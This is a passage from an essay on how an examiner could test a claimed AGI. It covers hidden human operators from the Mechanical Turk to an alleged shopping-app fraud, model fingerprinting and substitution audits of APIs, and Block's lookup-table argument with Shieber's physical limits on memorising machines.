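Even under the most testable definitions, such as OpenAI's charter and the Competent level, the examiner must rule out human help. Frauds that use hidden people are much older than computers. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Viennese court a life-size figure in Ottoman dress that sat at a cabinet and played chess. He opened the cabinet's doors before each performance so the audience could see the clockwork. Behind it, a chess master sat on a sliding seat and worked the figure's arm with levers. The machine, known as the Turk, won most of its games and appeared in public for 84 years. After a fire destroyed it, its owner's son revealed the secret in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857).

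Some people had guessed the truth earlier by reasoning about what machines can't do. *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* (1821) argued that a mechanism's movements are "necessarily limited and uniform", so a person must be directing the Turk. In an 1836 essay for the Southern Literary Messenger, Edgar Allan Poe pointed out that the Turk moved at irregular intervals and sometimes lost. He claimed that a pure machine would always win, because beating every opponent was in principle no harder than beating one.

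Both were right that the Turk hid a human player, but they were wrong about machines. Chess programs vary the time they take, and they lost to good players for decades. The conclusion was still reasonable in 1836, when nobody had built a machine that could do anything similar and a hidden player was easily the most probable explanation. Machines that write proofs and sonnets already exist, so the examiner can't argue this way and needs tests based on what *people* can't do.

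### Speed, volume and availability

Suppose she sends the stranger's system 1,000 different questions at once and receives a 500-word answer to each within a minute. Producing those 500,000 words in a minute would take 12,500 typists working at 40 words a minute. Even this figure is optimistic, because one typist would need twelve and a half minutes for a single answer, so twelve or thirteen people would have to share each one and make it read as a whole.

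The test works only if nobody could have written the answers before the questions arrived. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent, eudaemon_0, that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days on Moltbook, an AI-only discussion site that opened in January 2026. Almost half came within five seconds of the previous one, and some pairs of comments, each 500 to 760 characters long, arrived thousandths of a second apart. This strongly suggests automation, but a person could write two comments in advance and have a script post them together. The examiner's timings are better evidence because she chooses the questions and can include details nobody could predict, such as figures she has just made up. The response time then includes composing the answer as well as sending it.

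A clever fraudster would let a machine answer 990 of the questions and send only the ten hardest to people. Ten typists could finish those in twelve and a half minutes. The examiner might not find the delay odd, because many genuine AI systems also take longer on harder problems.

A recent American fraud case involves a similar excuse. Nate was a shopping app that claimed to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an April 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, its founder told investors that the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases". Prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. They say he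 raised more than $40 million. These allegations are not court findings.

An investor who tried ten purchases would probably have noticed nothing, since a few hundred workers can easily handle ten orders. The workers would have struggled with ten thousand orders at once. The prosecutors also allege that in autumn 2021, before the busy holiday season, the founder told his engineers to build simple bots to handle some of the transactions.

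To close the gap, the examiner has to send the hard questions in large numbers too. She must also allow for hidden people who type very little. A mathematician might read a problem, think for ten minutes and send the machine one line, such as "use induction on the number of edges", and the machine could write out the proof. Those seven words might be the only difficult part. The mathematician's thinking time limits how many problems he can handle. If each problem takes an expert at least ten minutes, he can deal with at most six in an hour, so 1,000 problems would need at least 167 experts. If fifty problems are due in fifteen minutes, each expert has time for only one, so fifty experts would be needed. If they are due in five minutes, no number of experts would be enough unless they could divide up the thinking on each problem.

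The problems have to differ in substance as well as wording. If the examiner produces fifty problems by changing the numbers in one, a single hint will be enough to solve them all. She also has to be able to mark the answers. Preparing fifty original problems from separate fields is therefore expensive, though it costs much less than a wrong verdict on a system worth billions. If the stranger's system passes, hidden experts become a very poor explanation of its success on *those* problems. She learns much less if it misses the deadline, because a machine working without hidden experts may also be slow.

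A hidden operator also sleeps and falls ill, and the machine may stop when he does. Poe noticed that Schlumberger, an assistant to the Turk's owner Johann Mälzel, was never visible while the machine was playing. In a passage reprinted in *Maelzel, Schlumberger and the Turk*, he adds that when Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, there were no exhibitions until he recovered. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* cited this as corroboration in June 1836. It is better evidence than Poe's views on mechanism, because an assistant's illness should not stop a real chess machine. The timing could still have been a coincidence, but Schlumberger was in fact one of the chess masters who operated the Turk.

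The examiner can look for similar coincidences by testing at random hours for several weeks, including holidays. She should compare the quality of the answers as well as checking that they arrive. A fraud could use shifts to cover the night, but may struggle to find three people who can each prove hard theorems and write good Portuguese verse. If the proofs are much worse every Sunday, she should investigate why.

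### When the timing is ambiguous

Nobody had tested the agents on Moltbook, so outsiders had to judge human involvement from the record the agents left. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site's unsecured database let people post directly as any agent. It also reports that another investigator found that several of the most famous screenshots of supposedly conscious machines were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

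Li estimated how common human involvement was by measuring regularity, which Poe had also looked for in the Turk. The software behind most of the agents ran them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours have the same mean but give about 1.7, which looks more like a person prompting an agent at irregular times. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1.0, which he classed as human-influenced.

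Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This shows that accounts with irregular timing tended to have attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts. Li also scored the content of posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, and found no significant association with timing.

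"Human-influenced" also covers very different things. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people wrote the files that set every agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so even an agent that posts on schedule is not fully autonomous. Li found four accounts that produced 32 percent of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second, and he describes them as bot farming. A pass on speed and volume therefore shows that a machine is doing the work, but the machine may still be carrying out one person's plan. That possibility matters more for the claim of benevolence than for the claim of AGI.

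### A known model under another name

If a machine is answering, one way to find out which machine it is is to ask it. In March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, and nobody said who had made it. When Reuters tried the chatbot, it replied that it was Chinese, that most of its training had been in that language, and that it had learned from nothing later than May 2025, according to the Reuters report carried in LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*. That date was one of the clues that led observers to guess that the model was DeepSeek V4, the next model from a well-known Chinese company. But Ground News' *Mystery AI ‘Hunter Alpha’ Sparks Speculation of Secret DeepSeek Launch* quotes one analyst, Umur Ozkul, who thought it probably wasn't.

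A week after Hunter Alpha appeared, Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars, revealed that the model was an internal test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* adds that a former DeepSeek researcher led the team. The clues had favoured a Chinese maker over an American one, but they fitted Xiaomi about as well as DeepSeek, which was the popular guess. Hunter Alpha's replies about itself were apparently honest, but the stranger could instruct a rented model to give a false name.

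Test scores are not much better at identifying a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One service sold access to what it called OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the answers looked more like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9 percent. A customer who checked only those scores would hardly see a difference, although the two models score 14.4 and 3.3 percent on competition mathematics.

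Statistical tests of identity instead compare how two systems word their answers, regardless of whether the answers are right. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question, but each model has characteristic probabilities of choosing particular words. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares these probabilities using only samples of the models' answers. The examiner could use this method to compare the stranger's system with a suspected model.

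1. She fixes a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and asked each model to continue them.
2. She collects about ten answers to every prompt from each system, using the same settings for both.
3. She measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. She averages these similarities within the reference sample ($\bar s_{PP}$), within the unknown sample ($\bar s_{QQ}$) and between the two ($\bar s_{PQ}$), and calculates the distance

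$$D=\bar s_{PP}+\bar s_{QQ}-2\,\bar s_{PQ}$$

5. She pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and calculates $D$ for each split. This shows how large a distance chance alone would produce. If the real distance exceeds 95 percent of the random ones, she concludes that the systems differ.

For example, suppose that two answers from the reference agree at 60 positions on average, two from the unknown system agree at 58, and one from each agree at 49. Then $D$ = 60 + 58 − 2 × 49 = 20. If the systems were the same, answers from different samples would agree as much as answers from the same sample, and $D$ would be close to zero.

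Gao and colleagues first tried the method on pairs whose differences they knew. With ten samples per prompt, its median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 percent against subtle changes, such as storing a model's weights at lower precision. Completely different models were easier to tell apart. Among 13 models, power was 100 percent for every pair except those within Meta's Llama family, where it was as low as 75 percent. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models and found that 11 had a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

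Zhang and colleagues combined this test with a fingerprinting program, LLMmap, which sends a system a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Of the 24 shadow endpoints they examined, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. They also checked both methods on six endpoints of their own, three of which served the wrong model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the right model 3 percent of the time and missed a substitution 5 percent of the time. The corresponding rates for the two-sample test were 4.67 and 18.67 percent.

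The examiner can use the second pair of figures to work out how far to move her odds. A finding of no difference is about five times as probable if the systems are the same as if they differ (95.33 divided by 18.67). A finding of a difference is about 17 times as probable if they differ as if they are the same. These ratios come from only three substitutions and would be lower for closely related models. Still, a detected difference is stronger evidence than a failure to detect one. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports an identification but does not prove it.

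### A system that matches nothing

If the stranger's system matches a known model, the examiner can use that model's public record, though the software around a model can also change its results. If it matches nothing, it may still be a known model, because the test is so sensitive that the stranger can easily spoil a match. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further with one pass through 1,000 examples, and their test could tell it from the original more than half the time. Standing instructions can have the same effect. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to every conversation. Their test flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, though the company was not accused of substituting anything.

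So an old model given a page of new instructions may not match the same model without them. The examiner can ask the looser question of whether the system is closer to some known models than to others. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually give similar answers, so a small distance suggests that two models are related. But some generations of OpenAI's models were not close to each other at all.

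A fingerprinting program has a related weakness, because it always finds a nearest entry in its database, even if the right one is missing. The examiner has no obvious cut-off distance beyond which to conclude that none of the entries match. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the distances of correct matches, from the official services, ranged from 11.8 to 20.0. The endpoint that looked like Qwen2.5-7B was 17.4 from that model's fingerprint, which is closer than the genuine GPT-4o-mini was to its own.

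Hunter Alpha, for example, was a Xiaomi model that the company had not yet released, so nobody outside Xiaomi had a labelled sample of its answers to compare with. Even a perfect identity test could only have ruled out the models on observers' list. It would not have shown that Xiaomi made the model, whether it was new or a modified old one, or how capable it was.

### Several systems behind one interface

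The stranger may also be using more than one system. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest company that answers only some requests with a different model. Such a company could also recognize an auditor's questions and send them to the better model, so the test questions have to look like ordinary requests. The examiner should likewise mix her hard questions with requests for recipes and holiday plans.

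Mei and colleagues designed their test for partial substitution, where a company advertises one model but sends some requests, say 10 percent, to a cheaper one. About 20 of every 200 answers then come from the substitute, and older tests tend to miss them. An honest company may change a model's settings, but this makes all the answers slightly more or less improbable under the original model, whereas a substitute adds a few very improbable ones. Mei and colleagues therefore run the advertised model themselves, calculate how improbable each answer is under it, and adjust for any shift that affects the whole batch. They then count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more improbable than expected.

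With 200 requests, the test had at least 69 percent power to detect a 10 percent substitution in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method, had no power in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared them. On 26 endpoints with no substitution, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the power on long answers was at most 7 percent, even with 400 requests or with a quarter of requests going to the substitute.

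This test requires the weights of the advertised model, and the stranger has not advertised one. The examiner can repeat it for each open model she suspects, but that won't reveal whether two unknown systems are taking turns. Comparing the system's proofs with its sonnets wouldn't help either, since a single model writes the two very differently. She can send the same prompts on Monday and Friday and compare the two batches of responses with Gao and colleagues' test, which they recommend for detecting changes over time. A difference might mean that the stranger has switched systems, or that the system has learned something since Monday, which she would expect of an AGI.

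It is more useful to set tasks that are hard to divide among specialists. Suppose a dispatcher sends mathematics to a theorem prover and everything else to a chatbot. The examiner can take a scheduling problem that the system has solved in mathematical notation and restate it without symbols, as an argument about wedding seating. If the system fails the second version, a dispatcher may have sent it to the wrong specialist. She can also ask for a proof, then for a letter explaining to a disappointed student where his different proof goes wrong, and then for a new problem that would have exposed his mistake. Separate specialists could do this only if something passed the relevant ideas between them. The better the system chooses and combines those ideas, the less its having several parts matters under a definition based on performance.

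## Whether something without intelligence could pass every test

Suppose the examiner is sure that a machine produced everything she recorded, without help from hidden people. She still doesn't know whether the machine thinks. A lookup table presumably doesn't think, so she needs to know whether anything like one could pass every test she might set.

Turing offered his imitation game as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which Shieber quotes, he described a simpler version. A jury questions a machine pretending to be a man, and the machine passes if the pretence is reasonably convincing. Each jury has to judge many times, and sometimes it questions a real man, so it can't just answer "machine" every time.

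In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could satisfy Turing's definition by looking up its replies in a complete dictionary of stored responses, which is not what people usually mean by thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block developed this remark into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

### Block's machine

Block defends a doctrine he calls psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. If this is true, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" Block means able to think or reason, not cleverer than average.

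He argues against behaviourism, and begins by improving its definition of intelligence. If intelligence is defined as passing the Turing test, the test can never be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine failed only because of a blown fuse. A disposition to pass is a better definition, but it makes a machine's intelligence depend on the judges, who can be too strict or too gullible. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

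Block therefore removes the judges. He supposes, generously, that somebody could say what makes a reply "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. Conversational intelligence is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. (He later replaces "disposition" with "capacity", so that a paralysed thinker still counts.)

This definition is hard to refute because it is difficult to imagine an actor who could fake intelligence perfectly, in reply to any question, without being intelligent. Pain is different. An actor can behave exactly as if he were in pain when he is not, so the behaviour is not sufficient for pain. Block's machine is meant to be an example of something that fakes intelligence perfectly without having it.

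People can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour, so the number of strings of sentences they can type in that time is also finite. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these strings on tape for the machine to use.

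1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. The two continue in this way until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to everything, so it is intelligent by the behaviourist's definition. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that no disposition or capacity to behave in a certain way is sufficient for intelligence, and that psychologism is true.

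The programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never hear the questions, unlike the chess master inside the Turk, so the examiner's tests of speed and volume would not expose them. Giving the machine pictures or a body would not defeat it in principle either. Block imagines intelligent beings whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of sequences that could arrive in an hour is finite too. Programmers could list them all and store a suitable movement for each.

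### Objections that do not concern size

Block rejects the possible objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, just as your ideas are yours even if your parents brought you up well. But when the table produces a clever pun, it is one that a programmer had already thought of.

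Another objection is that the machine would know nothing of events after the programmers finished. Block answers that a castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years could still be intelligent.

Block answers the objection that he is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Once you learn his method, which he read about in a comic book, you stop treating the games as evidence that he is intelligent. So our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows impressive performances to mislead us.

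In a footnote, Block says he thinks the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident and so copied nobody, because its processing would be just as elementary. It would still lack what he calls "richness" of information processing. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but argues that he doesn't have to, because you could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

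The most useful objection for the examiner is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last. A judge could keep the length secret or decide it at random, and the machine would have no reply once the test outlasted its stored strings. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could pass a ninety-year test and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one. If the behaviourist answers that people *could* go on forever if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory, he has to say which mental mechanisms matter and which merely interfere with them, and Block thinks no behaviourist can do this consistently.

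This reply protects his argument about definitions, but it doesn't help the stranger. The examiner only needs a finite test that is too long for any table to pass.

### How large the table would have to be

Suppose that a conversation contains only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000. There are then $1000^{100}=10^{300}$ possible strings of words. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so if every atom could hold one string, there would be room for only one in every $10^{220}$. Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only 100 of the 1,000 words could sensibly come next at each point, $10^{200}$ strings would remain.

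Block considers an even larger estimate, based on the psychologist George Miller's calculation that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ strings.

Block suggests ways to reduce how much the machine must store. Instead of whole conversations, it could store a tree that branches for each thing the interrogator might say but contains only one reply to each. Only the interrogator's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, which leaves $10^{750}$ branches. Limiting the speakers to the 850 words of Basic English would also reduce the $10^{300}$ strings in the 100-word example to about $10^{293}$.

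His main reply is that the machine has to be only *logically* possible. The behaviourist is trying to define what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a definition even if nobody could ever build the machine. He adds that the machine might be physically possible too, because if matter were infinitely divisible, any amount of tape could fit inside a human head.

Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts the first reply. He rejects the second because of the holographic principle, a result in quantum gravity that limits the information in a region according to its surface area, however finely its matter divides. He also thinks the size of the table matters, because a judge willing to accept a tiny chance of error can use it to rule the table out.

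### The test as an interactive proof

Shieber borrows an idea from theoretical computer science. In an *interactive proof*, a prover convinces a verifier by answering questions that she chooses at random. Suppose he claims to know that two networks, each with thousands of nodes, have different patterns of connections. Checking this directly would take her far too long. Instead, she secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the labels on its nodes and asks him which one it was. If the networks differ, he can tell from the pattern of connections. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so he can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

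The verifier never gets a proof in the ordinary sense, but she can make her chance of error as small as she likes. Shieber sees the Turing test in the same way, though he offers this as an analogy rather than as mathematics. If a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and a judge draws $k$ sequences at random, the probability that the machine replies sensibly to more than 75 percent of them is less than $e^{-k/16}$. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

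Good replies to the remarks a judge actually makes would take little memory to store, but the memory needed to store replies to half of all the remarks she might have made multiplies with every extra word. A pass is strong evidence that the machine could have handled the unasked questions too, so if it works by lookup, its memory must be enormous. Shieber then asks whether the universe could hold that much memory.

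A very generous 2007 estimate of the universe's storage capacity assumed that every cube of space with sides of about $10^{-35}$ metres could store one bit. This gives fewer than $10^{184}$ bits for the whole accessible universe, rounded up to $10^{200}$. Written English contains about one bit of information per character, or five per word, because much of what comes next is predictable. A sequence of about 140 words therefore has as many possible versions as the number of bits the universe could store, and a person can speak 140 words in less than a minute. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, the matching length would be only about 800 words, which takes four minutes to speak.

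That estimate lets the machine use memory anywhere in the universe. But a reply from a billion light years away would take a billion years to arrive. In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes the speed of light into account. The longest test that a memorizing machine could pass is

$$t=\frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

where $r$ is the radius of the memory, $\alpha$ is the density of storage (with the constant for the volume of a sphere included), and $\beta$ is the rate at which speech supplies information. At 200 words a minute, $\beta$ is about 16.7 bits per second. A memory as large as the universe gives 36.6 seconds. But memory more than 36.6 light-seconds away would be useless in a test that short. Reducing the radius to about 36.6 light-seconds gives 27.2 seconds, and repeating the step brings the answer to rest at 27.1.

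| Memory | Longest test |
|---|---|
| One bit in each of the tiny cubes, as far out as signals can travel in time | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, with the limit set by surface area | about 18 seconds |
| The size of the Earth, one bit in each cube | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, one bit in each cube | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The times differ so little because they depend on the logarithm of the storage. Doubling the storage adds one bit of conversation, or about 0.06 seconds. In *…“blockhead” argument…*, a blog post about the paper, Shieber puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds, which is no Turing Test at all".

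This seems decisive against a table that covers *every* question, but less so against one that covers the questions an examiner will probably ask. The critical length is an amount of unpredictable information, and converting it into seconds assumes that the examiner's questions are as varied as ordinary English. Suppose she always chooses from the same 1,000 obvious questions. Each choice then carries only about ten bits, and a table that covered every sequence of five questions would need about $10^{15}$ replies. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 100 petabytes, which is expensive but possible to build. She could talk to that table for several minutes without discovering what it was.

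She can easily make her questions less predictable, for example by asking the system to multiply two random forty-digit numbers. There are about $10^{80}$ such questions, so a table of all the answers would need roughly one entry for every atom in the observable universe.

Shieber's comparison also implies that she can't use the stranger's recordings of successful sessions, however long and varied, as a substitute for sessions in which she asks the questions herself. An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions, because anyone who watches or later reads the transcript can't tell whether the verifier chose them at random or agreed on them with the prover beforehand.

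### Why efficiency might matter

We hardly need an experiment to know that *some* machine could pass the Turing test, as Pruss (2024) argues. Suppose Alice is a typical human, who wins the imitation game about half the time against other people. A machine that gave the answers she would give to every possible series of questions would win just as often.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that anyone who thinks no computer program can pass such a test must mean that no *efficient* program can, since a finite table could pass a test of any fixed length. Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A program that needed $n^3$ units of memory for a conversation of $n$ words would need a million for 100 words,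 while the table in the earlier example would need $1000^n$, or $10^{300}$. Aaronson considers the view that an efficient program that passed would be intelligent because it was efficient, while a table with exactly the same behaviour would not be. He finds this view interesting but doesn't commit himself to it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested to Block a similar idea, that intelligence be defined as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted psychologism. He also thinks it excludes too little. He describes a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could run for a decade as easily as for an hour by solving the same equations over and over, with no explosion. Block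 says it would arguably not be thinking, but only calculating what you would do if you were thinking.

The particle example is much less convincing than the table. The computer would have to represent everything that happens in your brain when you think, and it is hard to see why this shouldn't count towards intelligence. Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far. But Block is right that a limit on storage is a condition on the inside of the machine. This matters less to the examiner than to Block, because physics guarantees that the stranger's machine meets the condition, so she doesn't have to open it to check.

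Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, by contrast, defines intelligence without considering computing resources. He generalizes the imitation game to any two kinds of agent, A and B. A member of B acts as judge and talks, with equal probability, either to another member of B or to a member of A pretending to be one, then has to say which it was. If the judge does at most slightly better than chance, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. On this definition, a big enough table would be at least as intelligent as anyone it could imitate. Mitropolsky defends the definition by arguing that two situations are the same if nobody can distinguish them by any means. But conversation is only one means, and an engineer who opened the two systems could easily tell a table from a brain.

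### Whether the table would really be unintelligent

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks that almost everyone who hears about Block's machine is too quick to agree that it doesn't think. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating some of its answers in advance and storing them. In principle, an automatic procedure could do this to an intelligent program until only a table of answers remained, and nobody would have to invent the replies. If the original program had mental states, McDermott argues, we should be willing to say that the table has them too. He thinks people reach the wrong verdict because they look at the simple lookup program when they should compare a person with the whole table.

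One could reply that the thinking took place while the procedure was filling in the table, and that the table only records it, as a book of chess games records somebody else's play. McDermott doesn't need to refute this completely, because he concludes only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. That is enough to weaken an argument that depends on the table being obviously stupid.

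He also shows how much such a table would have to contain. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so judges could detect a table that always replied at the same speed. Each stored answer therefore needs a time for every character. The judges also must not compare their conversations, or they might notice that the same table had supplied all the replies.

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes, as Block holds. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism instead of refuting it. He agrees with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

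This objection faces a difficulty because Block stipulates that every reply the machine could give in an hour is sensible, so no single reply within the hour can reveal a fault. The fault would have to show in a wider pattern of behaviour. For example, the machine stops at the end of the hour, and it can't discuss anything that happened after it was programmed. Block would answer that people also stop talking when they die, and that castaways don't know about recent events either. But a person doesn't stop talking after a length of time that somebody else chose in advance.

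Ben-Yami and Shieber give the examiner different grounds for confidence. If a pure lookup table's defect shows in its behaviour, as Ben-Yami argues, a good enough test can find it. Even if it doesn't, Shieber argues that no table that could exist would last more than half a minute of properly varied questions.

### Mixtures of storage and rules

A calculator can multiply any two forty-digit numbers, though no lookup table could hold all the answers. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred products of single digits and some rules for carrying. These are enough to answer $10^{80}$ questions, but following them would not make a machine generally intelligent. Ruling out a pure lookup table therefore does not rule out every unintelligent machine, and Shieber says that he has defeated only Block's argument.

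Block also notes that his machine never makes a mistake, whereas people misread questions, lose concentration and wander off the subject. Some would spend nearly every remark complaining about the test. He suggests that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small number of stored trees with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. Such shortcuts only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but they might postpone it for long enough to pass the test.

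McDermott complains that many readers of Block have concluded that clever programmers can always fake intelligence. He insists that the table in Block's argument be exhaustive and not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". His rule is a good one. We know that an exhaustive table would pass, although nobody can build it, but we don't know in advance that any set of tricks people can build would pass a demanding test. A sceptic therefore can't use either to give us reason to believe in a machine that is both practical to build and certain to pass.

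A combinatorial explosion also occurs when problems require several skills at once. Suppose that a machine has thirty separate tricks, one each for arithmetic, rhyme, travel plans and so on. These form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and the examiner can set problems that need any of these combinations. If the designers have to write a new trick for each combination, they will soon need an unmanageable number. If the existing tricks combine by themselves, the machine has some method for deciding what a new problem requires, and it becomes harder to insist that it has no general ability.

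It is unclear exactly where such a machine would begin to be intelligent, and there may be no sharp boundary. To pass every test, a machine that mixes rules with stored material would need either rules that apply far beyond the questions its makers had in mind, or so much stored material that the examiner's questions happened to fall close to it. She can test for the first by combining skills in unusual ways. The second is much harder to test for, because she doesn't know what the system has stored.

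### From performance to intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks start from a common informal definition: a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. But they say they are not stipulating a definition, and prefer to work out the concept from real and imaginary cases, such as Einstein, aliens and oracles. When they turn to evidence, they say that we *infer* other people's intelligence from their behaviour.

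These statements suggest two different arguments. If general intelligence is the ability to do the tasks, they only have to infer from success at the tasks somebody has tried that the system could do the rest. If general intelligence is something that explains success at the tasks, they also have to show that it explains the success better than anything else would. Critics who accuse them of behaviourism are attacking the first argument. Block's table is a serious problem for that argument but not for the second, since nobody thinks that a table is the best explanation of a language model's answers.

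The article sometimes appears to move from one argument to the other. Some critics say that language models lack a model of the world. According to Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, the article replies that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's machine could answer such questions sensibly, because its programmers would have stored the answers. It would therefore have a world model, and the reply works only if intelligence is defined by behaviour. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that the article defines general intelligence by human tasks but later calls requiring a body an anthropocentric bias. He says a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but would lack some core human abilities, such as motor control.

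*Turing cycles* (2026) finds another slip, from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) grants that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels. A machine that matched a six-year-old in every respect would then be both artificial and generally intelligent, but few people would accept it as an AGI. The stranger is claiming a level of intelligence as well as generality, so the examiner can't verify the claim just by showing that the system has some general intelligence.

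The argument from the best explanation is better, and the three tiers of evidence strengthen it in different ways. The lowest tier is conversation. Johnson reports a March 2025 finding from UC San Diego that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they chose the humans. A result like this excludes a pure table if the questions were varied. It is weaker evidence against a mixture, because the judges may have relied on signs of humanity that a few rules could imitate, such as a casual style.

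A casual style doesn't help a machine solve the olympiad and doctoral-level problems of the second tier, and these cover so many fields that a few tricks are very unlikely to be enough. A machine with a large stock of stored methods might still do well, since olympiad problems resemble earlier ones. The highest tier requires a revolutionary discovery, which nobody could have stored before it was made. Passing that tier would therefore be the strongest evidence of the three against storage, though not against a powerful method confined to one field. But few people have made such a discovery, and the paper is right not to require one of a machine when we don't require it of each other.

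The paper places current models past only the first two tiers, so its evidence does not rule out a large and sophisticated form of the mixture. It replies to sceptics who favour this explanation that hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" are dogma, not science. This is a fair complaint about anyone who explains each pass by adding another trick afterwards, because they have made no predictions that a result could count against.

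This criticism is unfair to a sceptic who says in advance where the system will fail. A machine that relies on stored methods, like Ruthenis's approximations to general intelligence, should do much worse on unfamiliar problems than on equally difficult familiar ones, while a general intelligence should show a smaller drop. The size of the drop would be better evidence than either score alone, but the examiner would need to know what the system had already encountered to measure it.

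## Allowing for an unknown training history

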